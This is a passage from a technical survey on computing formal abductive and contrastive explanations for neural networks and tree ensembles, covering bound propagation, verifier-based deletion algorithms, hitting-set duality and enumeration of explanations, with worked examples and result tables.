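All six networks are small. The fully connected ones have two hidden layers of ten ReLUs each. That is no more ReLUs than the largest networks of 2019 had, although these networks distinguish ten classes instead of two. The ACAS Xu networks have more ReLUs but only five inputs. De Palma and colleagues wrote in 2026 that subset-minimal explanations within a distance remain difficult to compute except for networks with tens of ReLUs or inputs with few features.

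Izza and colleagues also worked on distance-restricted explanations in 2024, using parallel queries and a search similar to binary search. According to Wu and colleagues, this search always needed more queries than there were features, because it restarted after finding each necessary feature. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) studies contrastive explanations within a distance, including the smallest ones.

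An explanation within ε also tends to be longer when small changes can easily alter the prediction. In a separate experiment with digits, Wu and colleagues found that explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for wrong ones, so an unusually long explanation may indicate that the prediction is wrong. They then trained the same type of network on adversarial examples to make it more robust. For correct predictions, the average fell to 128 pixels, and the share of images with an empty explanation rose from 4 to 52 percent.

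### The choice of ε

These explanations guarantee nothing beyond ε. In the small loan network, {1} is an AXp of the approval at ε = 0.2, so an income of 0.8 is enough for approval if savings and debt are close to 0.7 and 0.6. The network rejects an applicant with the same income and debt but no savings, (0.8, 0, 0.6), and {1} is again an AXp at ε = 0.2. An income of 0.8 thus explains both an approval and a rejection, which can't happen with ordinary AXps. The two explanations are consistent because each covers only inputs near its own applicant, but a reader who overlooks ε would probably think they contradict each other.

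The explanation also depends on the distance ε, which the user has to choose. For one handwritten 0, Wu and colleagues found that the network's prediction was robust to changes of 1 percent, so at that distance every pixel was irrelevant. With a large ε, the algorithm can free very few pixels, and the explanation covers most of the image. Wu and colleagues suggest colouring each pixel by the largest ε at which it is still irrelevant, to show how the explanation changes over a range of distances. The user can then choose a distance that suits the application.

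Wu and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that covering every possible input is neither necessary nor realistic. Some of the pixels in a 500-pixel explanation may be there only to rule out random-noise images that nobody would show the network.

This is a good reason to exclude noise, but a small ε also excludes many real images. Two people's handwritten 2s differ by far more than 5 percent in many pixels, so an explanation of one usually guarantees nothing about the other. The restriction works best when the expected changes are small, such as sensor noise or slightly different lighting. For a loan decision, where another applicant may have the same income and no savings, the ordinary definition is usually closer to what people want to know.

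## Neural networks: cheaper tests and removing many features at once

Many removal tests don't need an exact verifier. If letting a pixel vary barely changes the outputs, a rough estimate of the outputs' range is enough to show that the class stays the same. Recent explainers use such estimates to avoid slow verifier queries, and some also use them to remove many features in one step.

### Proving sufficiency with bounds

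Bound propagation starts from the ranges of the inputs and computes a range for each unit, layer by layer. The simplest version uses intervals. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, illustrate it with a small network that has two inputs, x₁ between 0 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.5:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂),  h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂),
o₁ = h₁ + h₂,  o₂ = h₁ − h₂.

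For the instance (0.7, 0.2), o₁ is 1.4 and o₂ is 0.4, so the network predicts class 1. The gap o₁ − o₂ equals 2h₂, which is positive exactly when x₁ > x₂. Otherwise the outputs are equal, which counts as a counterexample.

If each free feature may move by up to ε = 0.4 within its range, x₁ can fall to 0.3 and x₂ can take any of its values.

| Free | h₁ | h₂ | o₁ | o₂ | Result from intervals | True smallest gap |
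|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ | 0.9 to 1.2 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 1.1 to 1.7 | 0.4 to 1.0 | sufficient | 0.4 |
| x₁ | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.0 to 0.8 | undecided | 0.2 |
| both | 0.5 to 1.2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.7 | 0.0 to 1.2 | undecided | 0 |

In the first row, o₁ is always at least 1.1 and o₂ never exceeds 1.0, so the prediction must be class 1. In the second row the intervals overlap, although the network always predicts class 1. They overlap because bound propagation allows h₁ to be low in o₁ and high in o₂ at the same time. In the third row there is a counterexample, (0.3, 0.5). Overlapping intervals therefore don't show whether a counterexample exists, so bound propagation can prove that a set is sufficient but not that it is insufficient.

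Linear bounds are tighter because they preserve how each output depends on the inputs. When only x₁ is free, x₁ − x₂ is always positive, so the gap is exactly 2x₁ − 2x₂. Its minimum is 0.2, which settles the second row. If a ReLU's input a can be negative or positive, the method bounds max(0, a) above and below by linear functions of a. CROWN, a widely used method of this kind, passes these bounds back through the layers until they depend only on the network's inputs. The final bounds are still estimates, and they are usually looser for deeper networks.

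### What an undecided answer does to the deletion algorithm

When a test is undecided, the deletion algorithm keeps the feature, as it does after a timeout. The result is therefore sufficient but may contain unnecessary features.

This happens in the small network at ε = 0.2. There x₁ stays at or above 0.5 and x₂ at or below 0.4, so the network always predicts class 1 and the AXp is empty. Using intervals, the algorithm can drop x₂. But with both features free, the interval bounds allow o₁ to be as low as 0.8 and o₂ as high as 1.0, so the algorithm keeps x₁ and returns {1}.

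Such a set is minimal only in the sense that the bounds can't justify removing any other single feature. With intervals, one pass is enough to find such a set, because freeing more inputs never makes an interval narrower. CROWN's bounds can get narrower when more inputs are freed, because the linear functions it chooses depend on the ranges. A feature that fails one test may pass a later one, so an algorithm that uses CROWN has to test the remaining features again after each removal.

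Gomes and colleagues avoid the loss of minimality by passing every undecided test to an integer-programming solver. Even when the intervals don't decide a test, they tighten the solver's constraints and determine whether some ReLUs are active, which removes the binary variables for those ReLUs. The explanations are ordinary AXps that hold over the whole input domain, the same ones the solver would find alone.

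| Data | Layers × units per layer | Instances | Solver alone, total seconds | With intervals, total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar, 60 features | 6 × 8 | 21 | 17 | 32 |
| Digits, 64 features | 6 × 12 | 180 | 3,505 | 376 |
| MNIST, 784 features | 4 × 8 | 20 | 1,456 | 2,444 |
| MNIST, 784 features | 6 × 8 | 20 | 9,171 | 2,513 |

The intervals saved 89 percent of the time on the largest Digits network, but on several smaller networks computing them took more time than it saved. The total times are more trustworthy than the separate solver times. Gomes and colleagues report that the solver needed only 0.13 seconds for all 20 images in the last row, which is hard to believe because intervals can't show that a feature is necessary, so every feature in an explanation requires at least one solver call.

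### Explaining a reduced network first

*Explaining, Fast and Slow*, by Bassan and colleagues, makes the network smaller instead. The method merges units that behave similarly on the inputs allowed by a query, removing them and adding their possible contribution to the next layer as an interval. The reduced network outputs a range for each class instead of a single number.

These ranges always contain the original network's outputs. If the lower end for the predicted class is above the upper end for every other class, the original network must predict that class. A set that is sufficient for the reduced network is therefore also sufficient for the original.

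A set that is minimal for the reduced network may not be minimal for the original, because the reduced network's wider ranges may make a feature look necessary when it isn't. However, if a set is sufficient for both networks and minimal for the original, it is also minimal for the reduced one.

To test whether it can remove feature i, the algorithm does the following:

1. Build a reduced network for the inputs that the test allows.
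2. If the ranges prove that the class can't change, drop i.
3. Otherwise, take an input on which the proof failed and run the original network on it. If the class changes, keep i.
4. If the class stays the same, restore some of the merged units and return to step 2.

In the small network at ε = 0.4, the algorithm could replace h₁ with an interval. To test whether it can remove x₁, it holds x₂ at 0.2, so h₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.9. At x₁ = 0.3, h₂ is 0.1, so with the interval o₁ could be as low as 0.6 and o₂ as high as 0.8. But the original network outputs 0.6 and 0.4 on this input, so the input isn't a counterexample. Once the algorithm restores h₁, o₁ − o₂ equals 2h₂, which is at least 0.2, so the algorithm can remove x₁.

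The experiments started with 10 percent of the units and added another 10 percent at each refinement. After a successful removal, the next test starts at the level that just worked, because freeing more features makes the queries harder. Queries on the traffic sign network took an average of 1.9 seconds with 10 percent of the units and 15.7 seconds with 90 percent.

The baseline was the deletion algorithm on the full network with the same verifier, CORA. The table shows the average number of pixels left when a time limit expired and the average time for a complete search.

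| Data and network | ε | Time limit (s) | Full network: pixels | Reduced network: pixels | Full network: seconds | Reduced network: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.01 | 100 | 408.7 | 204.4 | 208 | 122 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.001 | 1,000 | 448.7 | 308.2 | 1,838 | 1,181 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 0.01 | 10,000 | 502.4 | 230.6 | 23,504 | 10,235 |

The smaller sets come from faster progress within the time limit. Given enough time and an exact verifier, both algorithms return the same set, because they try the features in the same order. Refinement also did better than any fixed level. On MNIST, the search left 507 pixels with the level fixed at 10 percent of the units, 286 at 50 percent and 373 at 90 percent. The gain was smaller for a ReLU version of the MNIST network, where the explanation shrank from 440 to 380 pixels with a 20-second limit.

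Bassan and colleagues prove that the final set is minimal for the original network, but the proof assumes that the verifier can decide every query once all the units are restored. CORA computes a set that contains all the possible outputs, and this set can be too large to decide a query. An exact ReLU solver can't handle the MNIST and GTSRB networks in the table either, because they use sigmoid units. In practice, we can be certain that a feature is necessary only if step 3 found a real counterexample for it.

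### Reusing work between similar queries

Explainers for tree ensembles already reuse solver results between removal tests. De Palma and colleagues do the same for neural networks in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*. Their program, FaVeX, keeps two kinds of results from earlier queries.

The first is the list of cases that branch and bound ended with. Suppose the verifier proved that feature 8 is removable by splitting on one ReLU and then splitting one of the two halves again, which gives three cases. If the next test also frees feature 9, these three cases still cover every allowed input, since each split includes both signs of the ReLU. The verifier only has to compute new bounds for each case and split further where they are too loose. It discards the list when the list grows too long, or when the previous query timed out during one-by-one testing.

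FaVeX also reuses the last input that came close to changing the class. It holds the previously freed features at their values in that input and varies only the newly freed one. This leaves a very small space, which FaVeX searches from 128 starting points in parallel. Any counterexample it finds is real, so the feature stays in the explanation and the verifier doesn't need to run branch and bound.

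FaVeX starts by testing blocks of features with binary search, like VeriX+, but gives each block only a tenth of the normal time limit. Once a single feature fails its test, FaVeX tests the remaining features one by one, because long runs of removable features are then unlikely.

De Palma and colleagues compared FaVeX with one-by-one deletion and with binary search, using the same verifier for all three. The table gives averages over 100 images for networks with two hidden layers.

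| ReLUs | Data | ε | Pixels | One by one: seconds | Binary search: seconds | FaVeX: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | MNIST | 0.1 | 70.9 | 183 | 65 | 21 |
| 20 | GTSRB | 0.05 | 352.3 | 518 | 345 | 26 |
| 100 | MNIST | 0.2 | 82.7 | 243 | 146 | 48 |
| 100 | GTSRB | 0.1 | 287.0 | 688 | 477 | 30 |
| 100 | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 204.2 | 468 | 198 | 14 |

On the larger GTSRB network, reusing cases reduced the time for binary search from 477 to 275 seconds. Restricting the search for counterexamples reduced it to 55 seconds, and switching to one-by-one testing reduced it to 30. These explanations are provably minimal wherever no query timed out. A few queries probably timed out on this network, since the average explanation size varied slightly between methods that should return identical sets.

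### When most queries time out

On convolutional networks with about 25,000 and 230,000 ReLUs, the ordinary deletion algorithm ran for 45 minutes to seven hours per image. It found no counterexamples, so it kept every pixel in those explanations because a query had timed out.

De Palma and colleagues therefore keep a feature in the explanation when its test times out, but let it vary along with the removed features in later tests. Those tests can then search more inputs for counterexamples. The method divides the explanation into features for which the search found a counterexample and features that remain undecided.

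In one example, a network classifies breast tumours from nine measurements. The ordinary algorithm removes features 1 to 5 and 8, finds a counterexample for 6, and times out on 7 and 9, so the explanation is {6,7,9}. When feature 7 may also vary, the search finds counterexamples for 8 and 9, and the explanation becomes {6,7,8,9}.

A counterexample found under this rule doesn't prove that the feature is necessary, because the altered input may also change undecided features that the explanation holds fixed. In the example, the same verifier had already proved that feature 8 is removable when 7 stays fixed. The set is sufficient but not always minimal, even relative to the verifier.

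| ReLUs | Data | ε | Ordinary rule: pixels | Ordinary rule: minutes | New rule: pixels | Pixels with a counterexample | New rule: minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | MNIST | 0.25 | 247.8 | 45 | 254.7 | 160.3 | 10 |
| 25,000 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 461.0 | 150 | 462.1 | 210.4 | 19 |
| 230,000 | MNIST | 0.25 | 452.0 | 239 | 456.7 | 207.3 | 74 |
| 230,000 | CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 730.7 | 425 | 733.3 | 467.0 | 109 |

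The new rule takes much less time and makes the explanations hardly any larger. But the evidence for the largest network comes from only three images per dataset, and an explanation with 733 of 1,024 pixels isn't easy to read. Reusing the cases from branch and bound didn't help on these networks, probably because a split that was useful for one query was rarely useful for the next.

### Removing a group of features with one certificate

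As in the loan example, an algorithm may be able to remove each of several features alone but not all of them together. In the small network at ε = 0.4, the gap is at least 0.4 if only x₂ is free and at least 0.2 if only x₁ is free. If both are free, the input (0.3, 0.5) produces a tie.

Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, solve this problem by adding up how much harm each feature can do. FAME stands for Formal Abstract Minimal Explanations. It uses CROWN to compute a linear upper bound on each rival's lead over the predicted class c. For every allowed input x and every rival r,

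oᵣ(x) − o_c(x) ≤ wᵣ · x + bᵣ.

Let Bᵣ be the value of the right-hand side at the instance v. If Bᵣ is negative, −Bᵣ is a budget. Freeing feature j can use up at most

kᵣⱼ = max { wᵣⱼ (z − vⱼ) : z is an allowed value of feature j }.

The algorithm can remove a whole group A if, for every rival r,

Bᵣ + Σ kᵣⱼ over all j ∈ A ≤ 0.

(A sum of exactly 0 could still allow a tie.) This is the slack test for linear classifiers, applied to a linear bound on the network.

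In the small network, class 2's lead is −2h₂. Since h₂ is never less than x₁ − x₂, the lead is at most −2x₁ + 2x₂. At (0.7, 0.2) this bound is −1, so it can rise by 1 before reaching 0. Letting x₁ fall by 0.4 raises the bound by 0.8, and letting x₂ rise by 0.3 raises it by 0.6. Either change alone keeps the bound below 0, but together they raise it by 1.4, to 0.4.

With two classes, FAME can find the largest group by sorting the costs. With more classes, a feature has a separate cost for each rival, and finding the largest group is NP-hard. FAME then uses a greedy rule. It divides each cost by that rival's budget, takes the highest of these shares for each feature, and frees the feature for which it is lowest. Boumazouza and colleagues give an example with budgets of 10 and 20:

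| Feature | Cost against rival 1 | Cost against rival 2 | Highest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |

The greedy rule frees feature 3 and then feature 1, which brings the two totals to 5 and 11. Adding feature 2 would raise the first total to 12, so it has to stay fixed for now. In the experiments, the groups that the greedy rule found in one round were on average within about nine features of the largest possible ones, and the rule was at least about nine times faster.

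### Recomputing the bounds

If every pixel can vary at once, CROWN's bounds may be too loose to leave any budget. FAME therefore computes them for inputs in which at most m pixels change. The certificate is still valid if the group contains at most m pixels. The algorithm tries different values of m and keeps the largest group it finds. It then lets that group vary freely, recomputes the bounds for at most m further changes, and looks for another group. When it can't find one, it tests the remaining pixels one at a time with CROWN.

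The result of this phase is minimal relative to CROWN, and a second phase can make it provably minimal. For each remaining feature, FAME first runs an attack to search for a counterexample, and marks the feature as necessary if the attack succeeds. By monotonicity, it can keep all these features at once. VeriX+ then tests the others with the exact verifier Marabou.

The comparison with VeriX+ used two MNIST networks at ε = 0.05 and two GTSRB networks at ε = 0.01. The averages exclude images whose class can't change within ε. FAME alone gives sets that are minimal relative to CROWN, while the other two methods aim for provably minimal sets.

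| Network | VeriX+: size | VeriX+: seconds | FAME alone: size | FAME alone: seconds | FAME, then VeriX+: size | FAME, then VeriX+: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280.2 | 14 | 225.1 | 9 | 224.4 | 14 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 159.8 | 57 | 122.1 | 6 | 113.5 | 34 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313.4 | 56 | 332.7 | 5 | 332.7 | 9 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338.3 | 185 | 322.4 | 7 | 322.4 | 138 |

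FAME alone was faster on all four networks. The exact phase then removed fewer than nine features on average, so it made the explanations only slightly smaller. FAME can return a smaller set than VeriX+ even without a proof of minimality, because an instance has many minimal explanations and the two methods reach different ones.

The results only partly support the claim that FAME's explanations are consistently smaller. They were larger on the fully connected GTSRB network. A single round of group removal there also left only 243 features, fewer than the full procedure left, which is odd because later rounds should only remove more. For the digits, Wu and colleagues had reported averages of 180 and 101 pixels for VeriX+ at the same ε on what appear to be the same networks. Both averages are below FAME's, so some of FAME's advantage may come from how Boumazouza and colleagues ran VeriX+.

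ResNet-2B is a CIFAR-10 network with shortcut connections between layers. At ε = 2/255, VeriX+ with Marabou ran out of time or memory on this network. One round of FAME removed an average of only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels, but recomputing the bounds raised this to 476 in about 32 minutes on a large GPU, leaving 548 pixels in the explanation.

The paper reports that the complete procedure, which adds the one-by-one tests, removes 241 pixels on average. Those tests can't put pixels back, so the two averages probably cover different images or settings, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. In either case, the sets are minimal only relative to CROWN, and nobody knows how much smaller a minimal explanation would be. ResNet-2B also has only several thousand ReLUs, compared with 230,000 in the largest network in the FaVeX experiments.

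### Using bounds and gradients to order the features

The algorithm can use bounds to estimate directly which features can do the least harm, and try those first. FaVeX frees each feature on its own, computes a lower bound on the gap between the predicted class and its closest rival, and tries the features with the largest bounds first. In the small network at ε = 0.4, linear bounds give 0.4 for x₂ and 0.2 for x₁, so FaVeX tries x₂ first. VeriX+ uses only the predicted class's own output, which can be misleading if a rival's output rises or falls with it.

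The next table gives the average explanation size for the networks with 100 ReLUs. FaVeX computed all the explanations, and only the order changed.

| Order | MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 94.0 | 851.6 | 310.6 |
| VeriX+ | 77.5 | 289.6 | 222.7 |
| Gap, interval bounds | 82.7 | 287.3 | 221.0 |
| Gap, tighter linear bounds | 102.4 | 287.0 | 204.2 |

Tighter bounds don't guarantee a better feature order. They gave the shortest explanations for photographs but the longest for digits. One likely reason is that each score is computed by varying one feature alone, whereas the later tests let hundreds of features vary together.

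A gradient is a score that takes less computation, since one backward pass through the network gives it for all features. It measures how quickly the gap changes at the instance as each feature changes. Multiplying its size by ε gives a rough estimate of the possible loss. But the slope at one point may not hold across the whole range, so gradients can be used to order the features but not to prove that one is removable. The coefficients in FAME's linear bounds play a similar role, and those bounds hold across the whole range. FAME recomputes the costs in every round, so it doesn't need an order chosen in advance, although its final one-by-one tests still follow one. Attacks that search for counterexamples also use gradients to choose the direction in which to change each pixel.

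Bassan and colleagues compared three pixel orders on MNIST. Explanations averaged 153 pixels when the algorithm started with the pixels to which the output was least sensitive, 176 when it used Shapley values (the scores that SHAP estimates), and 231 when it went through the image from one end to the other. The running times differed by less than 10 percent.

### Explanations in terms of internal features

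Some networks' decisions can be explained without listing pixels. A prototype network compares parts of an image with stored examples, called prototypes, and bases its prediction on the similarity scores. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that labels a bird a royal penguin and cites a royal beak with a score of 8, the highest of five scores. Another bird with the same beak score could still be classified as an emperor penguin if its emperor features scored 6 and 7. An abductive latent explanation therefore includes enough scores to guarantee the class. In this example, it is enough to state that the beak scores 8, the yellow neck patch scores 3 and no other prototype scores above 3, because the emperor class can then reach at most 81 points, and the royal class has 95 in that case. The method can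 also list distances between image parts and prototypes, and use the triangle inequality to bound the distances it leaves out, so it needs no solver. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extends these bounds to networks that measure similarity by angles or probability densities. The guarantee covers every image whose internal scores or distances meet the stated conditions, however different its pixels are. It doesn't identify which pixels can change without breaking those conditions, so it can't replace an AXp over the pixels.

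## Finding the smallest explanation and listing all of them

The deletion algorithm returns one explanation, which depends on the order in which it tests the features. Its removal tests can't show whether a shorter one exists or how many others there are.

### Why the smallest explanation is harder to find

When a search for an AXp stops, it has a counterexample for each feature it kept, showing that the feature can't be removed. These counterexamples don't rule out a smaller AXp that uses other features. For the rule x₁ ∨ (x₂ ∧ … ∧ x₇₈₄), deletion can stop at an AXp with 783 features although {1} is also sufficient. Removing more features can't produce {1}, because the longer AXp doesn't contain feature 1. The search would have to add a feature before removing others, and it would then have exponentially many sets to choose from.

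There is probably no fast algorithm for finding a smallest AXp, even for a decision tree, where finding one AXp of any size takes milliseconds. Finding a smallest AXp of a tree is at least as hard as vertex cover, the NP-hard problem of finding the fewest points in a network such that every line has at least one of them as an end.

To turn a network into a tree, the construction uses one yes/no feature for each point and one extra feature sⱼ for each line j. The tree tests s₁, s₂ and so on in order. At the first sⱼ that equals 1, it tests the two ends of line j and rejects if both are 0. In all other cases, including when every sⱼ is 0, it approves. The instance to explain has every point at 1 and every sⱼ at 0.

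This tree has one rejecting path per line. The instance conflicts with the path for line j on sⱼ and the two ends of the line, and these three features form a conflict set. As for any tree, an AXp is a minimal hitting set of the conflict sets. Each sⱼ appears in only one conflict set, so replacing it with an end of line j gives a hitting set that is no larger. A smallest AXp therefore has as many features as a smallest vertex cover has points.

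Finding a smallest AXp is harder still for classifiers whose sufficiency test is hard. An AXp with at most k features exists if there is a set of k features such that all inputs agreeing with the instance on that set get the same class. Questions of this form, "there is … such that for all …", belong to the class Σ₂ᵖ, which most computer scientists believe is larger than NP. Barceló, Monet and colleagues proved in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) that for neural networks this question is as hard as any in Σ₂ᵖ.

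A smallest CXp is easier to find than a smallest AXp. A CXp with at most k features exists if some input differs from the instance on at most k features and gets another class. This condition has no "for all", so the problem is in NP for any classifier that predicts in polynomial time. On a decision tree, the smallest CXp is the smallest conflict set.

### Hitting-set duality

The link between the conflict sets of a tree and its AXps is a special case of a rule that holds for every classifier:

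1. The AXps are the minimal hitting sets of the CXps.
2. The CXps are the minimal hitting sets of the AXps.

The proof uses only two facts from earlier: being a weak AXp and being a weak CXp are both monotone properties, and Y is a weak CXp exactly when F∖Y is not a weak AXp.

To prove the first statement, suppose a weak AXp X misses some CXp Y. Then F∖Y contains X, so by monotonicity F∖Y is also a weak AXp. That is impossible, because Y is a weak CXp. Every weak AXp therefore hits every CXp.

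Conversely, suppose X is not a weak AXp. Then F∖X is a weak CXp, and removing features from it one at a time leads to a CXp that shares no feature with X. So a set that hits every CXp must be a weak AXp. The weak AXps are therefore exactly the hitting sets of the CXps, and the AXps are the minimal hitting sets.

For the second statement, Y hits every AXp exactly when F∖Y contains no AXp, which means that F∖Y is not a weak AXp. This holds exactly when Y is a weak CXp. So the minimal sets that hit every AXp are again the CXps.

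For the approved loan applicant (1,1,1,1), the minimal hitting sets of the CXps {1} and {2,3} are the AXps {1,2} and {1,3}, as seen earlier with the loan tree. The converse also holds. Feature 1 alone hits both AXps, and a set without feature 1 needs feature 2 to hit {1,2} and feature 3 to hit {1,3}. The minimal hitting sets of the AXps are therefore the CXps {1} and {2,3}.

Ignatiev and colleagues derived the duality in 2020 from Raymond Reiter's 1980s theorem about diagnosing faulty machines. In Marques-Silva's translation, each feature is a component that works if it keeps its value from the instance, and the surprising observation is a different class. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components whose failure would explain the observation, so it is a CXp. A conflict is a minimal set of components that can't all be working, so it is an AXp.

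The duality also implies that if a CXp has only one feature, every AXp contains that feature. It gives a quick lower bound on the size of an AXp too. If no two of five CXps share a feature, every AXp has at least five features, because it must contain a different feature from each CXp. For the loan applicant, the CXps {1} and {2,3} share no features, so every AXp has at least two features. The AXps {1,2} and {1,3} have exactly two, so both are smallest.

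### Computing a smallest AXp

A smallest AXp is a smallest hitting set of the complete list of CXps. The following algorithm usually finds one using only part of the list, because it looks for a new CXp only when the ones it has aren't enough.

```
smallest_axp
    H ← ∅                         (the CXps found so far)
    repeat
        X ← a smallest set that hits every set in H
        if holding X forces class c
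            return X
        x ← the counterexample
        Y ← the features on which x differs from v
        reduce Y to a CXp and add it to H
```

Every AXp hits all the CXps, including those in H, so no AXp can be smaller than X. If X is sufficient, it is a smallest AXp. If it isn't, the new CXp has no feature in common with X, so the next candidate must be different. Each round adds a new CXp to H, so the algorithm must stop at the latest when H contains all of them.

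| Round | H | Features held | A rejected input | New CXp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | none | (0,0,0,0) | {2,3} |
| 2 | {2,3} | {2} | (0,1,1,1) | {1} |
| 3 | {2,3}, {1} | {1,2} | none | stop |

In the first round, the counterexample differs from the applicant on all four features, and deletion in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 reduces these to {2,3}. In the second round, the counterexample differs only on feature 1, so there is nothing to reduce. The algorithm returns {1,2}.

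Izza and colleagues reduce the set of features on which the counterexample differs before adding it. Marques-Silva describes a version that skips this reduction and adds the whole set. This saves sufficiency tests in each round, but larger sets are easier to hit, so they rule out fewer candidates. If every counterexample differs from the loan applicant on as many features as possible, the version without reduction tests at least six candidates instead of three.

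Finding X is itself NP-hard, but a MaxSAT solver can do it. Each set in H becomes a hard clause requiring at least one of its features, and each feature gets a soft clause that is satisfied when the feature is left out. The formula doesn't encode the classifier. For a decision tree, the number of rounds is at most one more than the number of rejecting paths, so the only hard step is finding the hitting sets. For forests and neural networks, the sufficiency tests are hard too, and there may be very many CXps.

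An interrupted search still gives a lower bound, since every AXp has at least as many features as the current X. If deletion has already found an AXp with nine features, the search can stop once X also has nine, because no AXp can be smaller.

Whether it is worth searching for the smallest AXps depends on the data. In the 2019 experiments with boosted trees, the smallest AXps were clearly shorter on the German credit data but no shorter on the lending data.

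### One optimisation per rival class

A smallest CXp can be found with one MaxSAT problem per rival class, without alternating between two solvers. For each rival r, the solver finds an input that changes the fewest features and on which r beats the predicted class c. The hard constraints encode the classifier and require r to beat c, and a soft constraint xᵢ = vᵢ for each feature favors keeping its original value. With K classes, this gives K − 1 solutions, and the features changed in the one with the fewest changes form a smallest CXp. If a smaller CXp existed, changing only its features would let some rival beat c, and the solver would have found a solution at least that small for that rival.

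The rival only has to score higher than c. Even if a third class scores higher than both, the classifier no longer predicts c. A user who wants to know how to reach a particular class needs further constraints that make it score higher than all the others.

Izza and colleagues suggest solving the K − 1 problems in parallel, or in sequence with an extra constraint requiring fewer changes than the best solution so far. They also suggest a single larger formula that covers all the rival classes, with variables that select one of them.

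The next table compares these CXps with the subset-minimal ones for tree ensembles. All figures are averages.

| Model | Subset-minimal: features | Subset-minimal: seconds | Smallest: features | Smallest: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forests with majority votes | 3.00 | 0.31 | 1.79 | 1.55 |
| Forests with weighted votes | 3.31 | 3.5 | 1.66 | 18.1 |
| Boosted trees | 1.88 | 1.3 | 1.52 | 4.3 |

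The smallest CXps took three to five times as long to compute. The extra 15 seconds halved the length of the explanation for weighted forests, while explanations for boosted trees became shorter by about a third of a feature on average.

Comparing scores probably accounts for part of the running time for models with weighted scores. In an ordinary sufficiency test, the MaxSAT encoding for tree ensembles avoids a long inequality by making the difference in scores the objective. Here the objective is the number of changed features, so the inequality must be included as a hard constraint. Izza and colleagues propose pseudo-Boolean solvers for it, which handle weighted sums directly. Forests that use majority votes only require counting, and they were by far the fastest.

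### Listing every explanation

A program can list CXps one at a time without finding any AXps. After finding a CXp, it adds a clause requiring at least one of the CXp's features to keep its value, then searches again. For the loan applicant, it might find {1} and add x₁, then find {2,3} and add x₂ ∨ x₃. No rejected applicant satisfies both clauses, so the list is complete.

This doesn't work for AXps. A single input shows that a set is a CXp, so a constraint on the input can exclude that CXp from the search. An AXp makes a promise about all inputs, and no constraint on one input can exclude it. The usual solution is a loop modelled on MARCO, an algorithm for listing minimal unsatisfiable subsets. It uses the duality to list both kinds of explanation together. Yu, Farr and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution*, give it in this form:

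```
list_all
    A ← ∅                         (AXps found so far)
    C ← ∅                         (CXps found so far)
    while some minimal hitting set Y of A is not in C
        if freeing Y allows another class
            add Y to C
        else
            reduce F ∖ Y to an AXp and add it to A
    return A and C
```

| Round | A | Features freed | A rejected input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
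| 1 | empty | none | none | AXp {1,3} |
| 2 | {1,3} | {1} | (0,1,1,1) | CXp {1} |
| 3 | {1,3} | {3} | none | AXp {1,2} |
| 4 | {1,3}, {1,2} | {2,3} | (1,0,0,1) | CXp {2,3} |
| 5 | {1,3}, {1,2} | no new candidate | | stop |

In round 3, freeing feature 3 leaves {1,2,4} fixed, which forces approval, and deletion reduces this set to {1,2}.

If freeing Y allows another class, Y is already a CXp and needs no reduction. Each feature in Y is the only one in Y that belongs to some known AXp, so fixing that feature again would fix the whole AXp and rule out any other class. If freeing Y doesn't allow another class, the loop extracts an AXp from F∖Y, which must be new because Y shares a feature with every known AXp. So every round before the last produces a new explanation.

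When the loop ends, A contains every AXp and C contains every CXp. If the loop had missed an AXp X, then X would contain none of the AXps in A, since no AXp contains another, so the features outside X would hit all of A. Those features would include a minimal hitting set of A, which the loop must have tested and added to C as a CXp. But X doesn't hit this CXp, which is impossible because, by duality, every AXp hits every CXp. So A is complete, and C is too, because the CXps are the minimal hitting sets of A.

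The main obstacle to listing all explanations is their number. Consider a classifier with 20 yes/no features that approves when at least ten of them equal 1, and an instance with all 20 at 1. Any ten features form an AXp and any eleven form a CXp, so there are 184,756 AXps and 167,960 CXps. Since no AXp can contain another, Sperner's theorem implies that no classifier with 20 features can have more AXps for a single instance. Finding a smallest explanation is trivial here, but the full list is too long to be practical to read.

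The loop can also run with the roles reversed. It then proposes minimal hitting sets of the known CXps, keeps those that force the class as AXps, and extracts a new CXp whenever one doesn't. The better version depends on what the user needs and how long the program can run. According to Yu and colleagues, the version that proposes CXps usually finds many widely differing AXps before it confirms its first CXp. Later, most rounds yield only CXps, and the reversed version works better for listing all the AXps. They therefore start with the version that proposes CXps and switch to the reversed one when new AXps become rare.

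### Scoring features by their share of the AXps

A long list of AXps is easier to use as a summary. Formal feature attribution scores each feature by the share of AXps that contain it:

score of i = (number of AXps that contain i) / (number of AXps).

For the loan applicant, steady income scores 1, home ownership and a guarantor score 1/2 each, and long custom scores 0. Unlike SHAP scores, these are computed directly from exact explanations. But they ignore the length of an AXp, so appearing in an AXp of twenty features raises a feature's score as much as appearing in an AXp of two.

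Computing the exact scores requires counting the AXps. Yu and colleagues state that computing a feature's score is #P-hard even when all the CXps are known and each has only two features. #P is a class of counting problems, and #P-hardness is usually stronger evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness. Their published proof has an error in its count of the AXps in the construction, but a simpler construction proves the same result.

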